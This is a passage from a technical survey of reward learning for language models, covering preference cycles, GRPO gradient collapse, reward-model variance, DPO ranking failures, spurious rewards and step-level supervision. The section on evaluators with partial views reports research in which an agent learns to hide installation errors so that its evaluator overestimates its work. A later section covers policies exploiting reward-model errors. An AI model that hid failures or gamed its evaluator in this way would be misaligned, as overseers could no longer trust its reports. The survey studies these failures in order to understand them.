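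In the example, a representation that doesn't distinguish T from G makes every *q* equal to one half. The embedding loss is then 0.08 bits per comparison, and the agreement cost is zero. A representation that distinguishes all three explanations has no embedding loss, but its agreement cost is 0.08 bits even with the best possible scores, so the added detail doesn't reduce the total loss.

Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As representations grew more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The decomposition alone can't explain that minimum, because a reward model can ignore added detail, so with a perfect fit the extra detail would never increase the total loss. The increase must come from restrictions on the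 scores or from imperfect fitting. The result is therefore a weak reason to prefer a coarser reward model, but it shows that a finer one cannot remove the loss caused by cycles. The researchers prove a similar result for *direct preference optimization*, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a single evaluator whose preferences contain no cycles may not see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who reads only the log of an AI agent's work. The agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.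 An evaluator who seldom suspects a hidden error will prefer that log to one that shows an error, and training then teaches the agent to hide its errors.

The researchers call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy earns better feedback by making the evaluator overestimate its results. The opposite failure, *overjustification*, occurs when a policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. In their example, the agent installs the Python package NumPy, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. A skeptical evaluator assumes that the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not have. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any worse policy that standard RLHF favors over the best one must show at least one of these failures.

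In their model, the evaluator forms a probabilistic belief about what happened and compares expected *returns*, the total reward over an episode. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's verdict as a judgement of what the agent actually did, but developers who knew the evaluator's beliefs could treat it as a judgement of what the evaluator thought the agent did. With the simulated robot hand, they would take the approval to be for grasping the object, which is what the evaluators believed they saw.

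Even with known beliefs and unlimited comparisons, the feedback may not settle the true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that it determines them up to an added constant, which is harmless, and an *ambiguity*:

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

The matrix **B** turns the returns of all possible episodes into the evaluator's expected returns. Its kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves those expectations the same. The image of **Γ**, im **Γ**, contains the returns that can arise by adding up rewards for individual states. The ambiguity consists of the changes that are in both ker **B** and im **Γ**.

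For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, and the true returns are 6 without suppression and 2 with it. The feedback gives only the average, 4. Returns of 0 without suppression and 8 with it have the same average, and a policy trained on those returns would suppress the messages. In the NumPy example, by contrast, the ambiguity is zero, so the feedback determines the returns even though the evaluator never sees everything.

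The researchers compared the two approaches in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modeled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the setting where that version failed and in one where it succeeded, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The main practical obstacle is that the method needs the evaluator's probabilities for entire sequences of events, and people do not form such detailed beliefs.

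*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The return is the sum of the features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator believes that none of the four is vulnerable, the scores give no information about how bad a vulnerability is, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them. Scoring a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, solves the problem. If the evaluator gives it −4 and gives 1 to the code with the missed vulnerability, believing that the two are otherwise alike, then a vulnerability must be worth −5. Developers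 can also apply this value to the missed vulnerability. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if every possible outcome's features are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the evaluator believed were present.

This correction works only if a person or system can detect the vulnerability and knows that the evaluator missed it. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a capable AI model's internal representations, and perhaps prompting that model to think like a typical evaluator. They show that the features need not match the evaluator's own as long as they can express the same values and beliefs, but they have not tested the proposal.

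Evaluators' feedback can also depend on what they expect an agent to do next. In a human study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities influenced their preferences. A reward model's inputs can also be too limited. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish histories that deserve different rewards. Giving it probabilities for the hidden state can help, but errors in the learned model of the environment then carry over into the reward.

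### How much a given number of comparisons can achieve

If one evaluator sees everything and judges consistently, the number of comparisons still limits how much a policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove the bound

gain ≤ *s* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The gain is the increase in average true reward over the base policy, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed between the new policy and the base policy. In the model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability *p*.

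*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so at best it picks the best of these suitable ones. The highest of *N* normal draws exceeds the mean by at most *s*√(2 log *N*) on average, which explains the logarithm and the square root. The limit from *K* has a similar form because always choosing the best of *N* samples produces a divergence of roughly log *N*.

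With *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and a million allow 4.45. A hundred times as much feedback raises the ceiling by 37 percent. If the developers hold *K* at 2, the ceiling is 2 in both cases. Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and policies that achieve gains of the same order, even when the evaluator's choices are noisy. They conclude that *K* should grow roughly in line with log(*pM*), because a smaller budget wastes feedback and a larger one risks letting the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

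The test of the predicted curve used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. Smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its choices, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3 percent for √*M* and 57.1 percent for *M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0 percent, but √(log *M*) fit better for the two larger models. The gain still grew slowly when noise changed about a third of the labels.

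These results support the shape of the curve more than the exact ceiling. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pair, but the trained reward models generalized to prompts they had never seen. The researchers also didn't train a policy, and instead selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced. The measured gains therefore show what the comparisons made possible, and a policy trained on the same scores may achieve less.

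## Why an accurate reward can leave a model almost unchanged

A reward may contain everything a policy needs and still change the policy very little, because the effect of an answer's reward depends on how often the policy already gives that answer.

### When the right answer is rare

Take one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number, or *logit*, for each. This simplified model is a *tabular policy*. (A real language model computes logits for tokens, and its answers share weights.) The softmax function turns the logits θ into probabilities:

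π(*y*) = exp(θ(*y*)) / Σ exp(θ(*z*))

The sum runs over all answers *z*. The average reward is *J* = Σ π(*z*) *r*(*z*). Raising θ(*y*) increases π(*y*) at the rate π(*y*)(1 − π(*y*)) and reduces the probability of every other answer *z* at the rate π(*y*)π(*z*). Multiplying each change by the answer's reward and adding them up gives

∂*J*/∂θ(*y*) = π(*y*) (*r*(*y*) − *J*)

The bracket is the advantage. The factor π(*y*) means that a rare answer has little influence on the update, however good it is.

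Suppose the policy solves an equation correctly with probability 0.001, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the right answer's logit is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, which is also the variance of the reward. Learning therefore starts very slowly and speeds up as the right answer becomes more common. If there are many wrong answers and each is unlikely, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 74 times as long as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

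This calculation averages over all possible answers, whereas real training has to sample them. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, draws a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If each rollout has a 0.1 percent chance of being correct, a group of 8 contains a right answer with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 percent. In the other 99.2 percent of groups, every advantage is 0 because all 8 rewards are equal, and the policy learns nothing. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens, so the usual monitoring can miss it.

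A group gives no signal when all its rollouts succeed, just as when they all fail. If rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *g* gives no signal with probability *p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*. For groups of 8, this probability exceeds one half when *p* is below about 8 percent or above about 92 percent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 percent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

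*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and reports a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. A better model fails on fewer problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing gradients on those problems reduce performance.

### What helps when every rollout fails

The simplest remedy is to sample more. Using 64 rollouts instead of 8 raises the chance of including the right answer from 0.8 to 6.2 percent, but takes eight times as much compute.

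Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the rare informative groups, but the uninformative groups still contribute nothing. If one rollout in 8 succeeds, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, so the group counts three times as much. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) also points out that the division gives some rollouts a disproportionately large weight, which does harm if the only success was a lucky guess.

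With a learned reward model, the division can turn scores of 0.51 and 0.50 into the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. This helps if the 0.01 difference reflects quality, but if it is noise, the noise changes the policy as much as a real difference would.

Developers can also choose easier prompts. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a policy trained with GRPO learns most from prompts on which some of its rollouts succeed and others fail. A method called DAPO therefore resamples when all the rewards in a group are equal. This avoids wasted updates, but the hardest prompts contribute nothing until practice on easier ones makes occasional success likely.

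*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes other methods that give such groups nonzero advantages, such as using the policy's uncertainty about each token. These methods change the weights, but the reward still contains no information about which failed attempt was closer to being right.

Hints make success more likely. If revealing part of a worked solution raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.2, about 83 percent of groups of 8 attempts will contain both successes and failures. Developers need a correct solution to draw the hints from, and they have to withdraw the hints gradually, as Amani and colleagues did in the parity task.

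Supervised fine-tuning on a full demonstration avoids this problem. It raises log π(*y*), whose gradient with respect to the right answer's logit is 1 − π(*y*). In the example, this is 0.999, about a thousand times the policy gradient. Developers can also train the model on written critiques of its failed attempts, which may contain the information that a series of zero rewards lacks.

### Perfect rankings and flat objectives

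A learned reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, but it often gives them similar ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is then at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated from the reward model's scores for answers sampled from the starting policy, then averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold, but the actual time can grow much more. In the example of the rare right answer, the actual time grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*.

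When the variance is low, the objective is *flat*, meaning that small changes to the weights barely alter the average reward. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small. This is needed to conclude that training is slow, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a highly accurate model can still give answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow. They also prove that some almost completely inaccurate reward model makes improvement much faster, which it can do by scoring one very good answer far above all the others.

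The best reward model provably depends on the policy being trained. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a good algebraic solution and another only to a good graphical one. A policy that sometimes uses algebra but almost never draws a graph will improve quickly with the first and hardly at all with the second. The opposite is true of a policy that draws graphs and avoids algebra.

All three results assume exact gradients and very small steps. The time bound covers any model that produces tokens through a softmax, but the other two results cover only tabular policies. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so none of the results implies that accurate reward models are bad for training.

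The researchers tested these conclusions on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores so that the ranking stayed the same but the differences shrank. Four of the seven rewards show the range:

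| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward (ArmoRM's score) much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

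After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of answers) predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to have low variance.

A second experiment used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

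Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise from estimating the gradient with a few samples. In the researchers' preliminary tests, such scaling did not change the pattern. Learning depends on how clearly the scores separate good answers from bad ones, relative to that noise.

### Partial credit for mediocre answers

A reward that varies a lot at first can also become flat because of what the policy learns. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.001 and a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has probability 0.2 and a reward of 0.8, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64. By the formula for the logits, the upward push is 0.0016 for the right answer and 0.29 for the mediocre one, about 175 times as large. The policy learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, so almost every rollout earns 0.8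 and little variance remains to change the policy further.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer the minimum score avoids the delay, so an error in the reward can speed up learning. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the model learn the best one.

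The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to meet two constraints in the same response. One such constraint was starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from partial credit, but it learned both from the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

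In some cases, partial credit taught the model both constraints when an all-or-nothing reward failed to. This is expected if no rollout in a group met both constraints, because an all-or-nothing reward then gives no signal. The right choice of reward therefore depends on how often the policy already produces a fully correct answer.

### Better reward models and the policies they train

Before the work by Razin and colleagues, several teams had found that better reward models made surprisingly little difference to the policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open language model, with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), another policy-gradient method. A reward model with 13 billion parameters raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 56.8 to 62.2, and one with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, raised it to 62.8. Most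 of the difference between the two came from grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 53 percent with the smaller reward model and 58 percent with the larger.

Training the smaller reward model on more data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly less than before.

The better reward models did contain more useful information. In *best-of-n* sampling, a reward model picks one of several answers from a fixed policy. When choosing among 16 answers, the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised performance on a subset of the benchmarks by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 points for the original, smaller one.

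A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. This difference could explain the contrast, but Ivison and colleagues did not report reward variance. The choice of prompts also mattered. When they trained on prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, the large reward model helped raise accuracy from 46 to 62 percent.

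Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preferences reversed. Each model served in turn as the true standard for judging the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with PPO. More accurate reward models tended to produce more improvement, but models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

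*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The experiments used T5, an older family of language models, on a question-answering dataset. The evidence is weak, because the reward models that judged the final answers were only 70 to 78 percent accurate, about the same as the best of those used in training. The results only partly fit the variance explanation, because the best reward models gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality.

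*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-n performance across 113 reward models. In its PPO experiments, which used 17 of these models, the weakest trained worse policies, but above a modest level of accuracy the policies were about equally good. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. This agrees with the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, although the experiments don't show that low variance caused this drop.

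A policy trained with an accurate reward model can do badly because it learns from the reward and exploits its errors, rather than because it fails to learn. This happened in two studies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The policies trained on them both earned steadily rising rewards, but one kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes reward models that performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

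Better reward models can also help a lot. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that POLAR-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average score on 20 benchmarks by 9.0 percent. A smaller version scored about as well in preference tests but was clearly worse for reinforcement learning, so those tests did not detect a difference that affected training.

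Shang and colleagues modified the accuracy measure to exclude ranking errors that should do no harm, such as those among answers that score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Developers still can't reliably predict how much a reward model will improve a language model without running the training.

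### How far the KL penalty lets a policy move

A flat objective makes learning slow. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move even with unlimited training. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ the starting policy, the best possible policy is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

In the example where the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, a penalty of β = 0.1 lets that probability rise to at most 96 percent. The limit is 13 percent with β = 0.2 and 0.7 percent with β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the model would still give a wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, however long it was trained with a perfect reward.

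The penalty also acts when the rewards give no signal. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that when all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL term remains in the update. If the policy has already moved, that term pulls it back towards where it started. In the paper's experiments on training agents to operate phone apps, the share of such groups tended to rise during training.

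Without the penalty, the policy can exploit a reward model's errors more freely. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, and a more accurate reward model produces more improvement within that limit. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter reward model also worked well with weaker penalties than the smaller one did.

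### Preferences that stay in the wrong order

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't depend on sampling a success. It can still leave a pair in the wrong order. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, its loss is −log σ(*m*), where

*m* = β [log(π(*w*)/π(*l*)) − log(π₀(*w*)/π₀(*l*))]

The margin *m* measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer since training began, not which answer is now more likely.

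Suppose the starting policy gives the rejected answer e²⁰ times the probability of the preferred one. This can easily happen in long texts, since an average advantage of 22 percent per token is enough over 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises *m* to 1.5, the loss falls by about 70 percent, to 0.20, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. The preferred answer becomes the more likely one only when *m* passes 2 and the loss falls below 0.13. The gradient from this pair also shrinks as *m* rises, as in gradient starvation.

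Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general condition. If the starting policy assigns the rejected answer e^*c* times the probability of the preferred one, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(β*c*). They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected less than 10 percent of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. They repeated the experiment with two other language models, but only on this dataset.

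The built-in KL penalty explains some of these failures. If 75 percent of people prefer *w* to *l*, perfect training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of *w* over *l* by 3¹⁰, or about e¹¹, which would not reverse an initial disadvantage of e²⁰. But the researchers calculated that perfect training would typically have ranked 93 to 99 percent of pairs correctly, whereas four public models ranked only 40 to 42 percent correctly. Most of the gap therefore comes from training that stops far from the optimum. Length also lowers the scores, because longer texts have lower probabilities and preferred answers tend to be longer. After an adjustment for length, the models ranked 53 or 54 percent of pairs correctly.

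A policy that misranks a pair may still have learned something, because it may write neither answer in the pair when asked. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO raised the average score of Tülu 2 13B from 56.8 to 61.0. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of new answers rose together early in training but later moved in opposite directions. They suggest starting from a stronger policy, or collecting new preferences on the policy's current answers during training.

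### Gains from random rewards

Rewards can also improve a model without containing correct information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Several other model families showed no comparable gain from random rewards.

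A random reward contains no information about the answer, and its average advantage is zero for every rollout, so the effect must come from elsewhere in the training. *Spurious Rewards* points to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO and PPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds a fixed multiple of its old value. If the limit is a 20 percent increase, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore favor what the policy already tends to do.

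One such habit is Qwen2.5-Math's use of code in its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65 percent to over 90 percent, and that accuracy rose along with it. The model could already reason this way, much as Tsilivis and colleagues' parity model could already write out its steps.

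Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent without any training. The model evidently had much of this ability before it received any reward.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems in the pretraining data, which would let later training bring out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers responsible for this recall. However, it assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, which is part of what it sets out to explain.

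Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping bias or memorization explains why random rewards can improve a model. They prove that the bias from clipping is too small to be a meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the policy's answers less varied, but they found that this alone does not guarantee better performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which memorization by Qwen-Math cannot explain. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

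A policy can become more accurate after training without having used the content of the reward. In the Qwen experiment, random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, so someone who had run only the correct rewards might have attributed the whole gain to their content. To isolate the effect of the content, experimenters need a second run with the same prompts, training method and number of steps, but with rewards unrelated to the answers. They should also test the result on several model families and on problems written after the models' training data were collected.

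## When labels on each reasoning step add something to labels on the answer

Developers have had mixed results with labels on individual reasoning steps, and labels on the final answer can often replace them, though at a moderate disadvantage. In theory, step labels should teach a model more, because a reward for the final answer affects every step of a solution alike.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

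Researchers call the problem of tracing a result back to the steps responsible for it *credit assignment*. In the equation example, a process label marks step 4 as the mistake, while a learner with only outcome labels has to compare several solutions to find it.

Step labels help most when complete successes are rare. Suppose a problem has five steps and the policy independently gets each one right with probability 0.3. A whole solution is right 0.24 percent of the time, and only about 2 percent of groups of 8 rollouts contain a success. In the other groups, an outcome reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. But in 94 percent of groups, some rollouts get the first step right and others get it wrong, so labels on that step give the policy something to learn from.

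### When outcome labels can replace step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed collection of solutions with *H* steps each. At each step, the model is in a *state* (the situation so far), takes an *action* (the next step) and earns a reward. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. They prove that a learner can convert outcome data into process data as follows:

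1. Split the solutions into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a model that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in a solution add up as closely as possible to its known total.
3. Use this model to fill in the step rewards for the second half.
4. Run any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm that needs step rewards.

Compared with the best policy, the conversion costs at most an amount of order

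*H*^(3/2) √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

in total reward, on top of the algorithm's own error. Here *n* is the number of solutions, |*R*| the number of reward models under consideration (one of which must be correct), δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and *C* a measure of coverage. To keep the error constant, *n* has to grow with *H*³. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires up to eight times as many solutions, which is a polynomial cost.

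*Coverage* describes how well the data represent what a new policy might do. For each state and action, the ratio is how often the new policy takes that action in that state, divided by how often the policy that produced the data does. *C* is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy always adds 1 at step 4, and the old one reached the same line equally often but added 1 only 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 10. If the data never contain the right step, *C* is infinite and the guarantee is empty. In the basic version, the data must cover every policy the learner might choose. An algorithm that assumes the worst where data are scarce needs coverage only of the best policy.

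*C* depends on single steps rather than whole solutions, which can make it much smaller. Suppose the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, and no choice affects the later states. Any particular solution then appears about once in a million attempts, but each option appears half the time at its step, so *C* is only 2.

Covering single steps can be enough, even though the fitted rewards can contain errors that cancel in the total. A reward model that fits the totals well can't make many such errors in states that the data often visit. For example, if the model overrates one way of reaching the line 6*x* − 1 = 4*x* + 9 by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, errors in the later steps can't cancel both, because what follows the line does not depend on how a solution got there. Some of the totals therefore come out wrong.

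This argument applies poorly to language models. If the state is the entire text so far, two solutions that word the first line differently never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps at the token level then essentially means covering whole solutions, and the ratio can grow exponentially with length. They conclude that any experimental gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information. That conclusion is safer for a robot that returns to the same positions than for a language model, unless the learner treats different wordings of an equation as the same state.

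### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Developers can also estimate step rewards without human labelers. They stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it many times, and count the correct answers. Suppose 60 percent of the continuations from step 3 succeed, but after the sign error in step 4, only the 5 percent in which the model corrects the error do.

The *Q-function* is the expected reward after a step, which is 0.05 for step 4. The *advantage function* subtracts the expected reward before the step from this value, so step 4 has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. This applies the idea of a rollout's advantage to a single step.

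Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function is a valid step reward, whichever policy finishes the solutions. If μ is that policy and *J* the average true reward, then for any new policy π

average sum of advantages under π = *J*(π) − *J*(μ)

When the advantages are summed along a solution, each intermediate expectation is added after one step and subtracted at the next, so all but the first cancel. *J*(μ) does not depend on the new policy, so raising this sum raises the true reward by the same amount.

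The Q-function has no such guarantee, because it can count the same expected reward more than once. In their counterexample, the model first goes left or right, which earns nothing yet. It then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 on the left, or 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The finishing policy μ goes left and always makes the worse second choice. A new policy that makes the better second choice would get these totals:

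| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on the Q-values goes right and loses a third of the possible reward. The Q-value for going right includes the 1/2 that μ would earn there, and the Q-value of the second step then counts the reward on the right again.

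### A total that hides what the steps reveal

A learner that collects its own data must also decide what to try. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are still nearly as good as process rewards if *coverability* is bounded, meaning that some distribution of data would cover everything the policies under consideration might do. The learner doesn't need to have this data. Under this condition, their algorithm needs only about *H* times as many attempts as a standard algorithm with process rewards.

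They also construct a two-step problem in which the difference is exponential. The learner picks an arrow *a* of length 1 in *d* dimensions from a large set, and one arrow in the set, *v*, is the hidden target. The product *a*·*v* measures how closely the two arrows align. It is 1 if the learner picks the target and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are

first step: (1 + *a*·*v* + *bonus*) / 3

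second step: (1 − *a*·*v*) / 3

where the bonus is 1/3 for the target and 0 for every other arrow.

With process rewards, the second reward shows how close the arrow is to the target, so the number of attempts the learner needs grows roughly with *d*². The total reward doesn't show this closeness, because the *a*·*v* term cancels. Every wrong arrow earns 2/3 on average and the target earns 7/9, so a learner that sees only totals has to try the arrows one by one. The number of arrows can grow exponentially with *d*, and in 100 dimensions the construction can include over 600 million. Coverability is unbounded here because no distribution of data can cover so many different first moves well.

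Few reasoning tasks have step rewards that cancel this exactly, but a grading scheme could come close if it gave points for detail in one step and deducted the same number for length in the next.

Chen and colleagues also show that an online learner can get stuck on a worse option if it first fits step rewards and then acts on them, as in the reduction for fixed data. Suppose the first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option A or 0.19 for option B. A learner that has tried only B has seen a total of 0.39. This total also fits a false reward model in which the first step earns 0 and the second earns 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. B earns more under the false model, so the learner may keep choosing it and never discover that A is better. A single label on the first step would rule out the false model. With outcome rewards, their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing its reward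 model and its estimates of future reward together, favoring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

### Labels every few steps

Developers can label some of the reasoning steps, rather than every step or only the answer. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyzes how far back a mistake can be detected from the outcome and how much these occasional labels help. Emadi models reasoning as a chain of states defined by meaning, so different wordings of *x* = 5 count as the same state. Each later step makes the effect of an earlier one harder to detect, because it may repair an old error or introduce a new one.

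Suppose each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference between the results of a sound and an unsound step. (The measure of difference is the χ²-divergence, which reflects how easily one can tell two distributions apart.) Judging a step that lies *k* steps before the outcome then takes at least about

*n* = 1 / (η^*k* Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² is the difference immediately after the step. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, they reach back only 32. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps even at η = 0.9.

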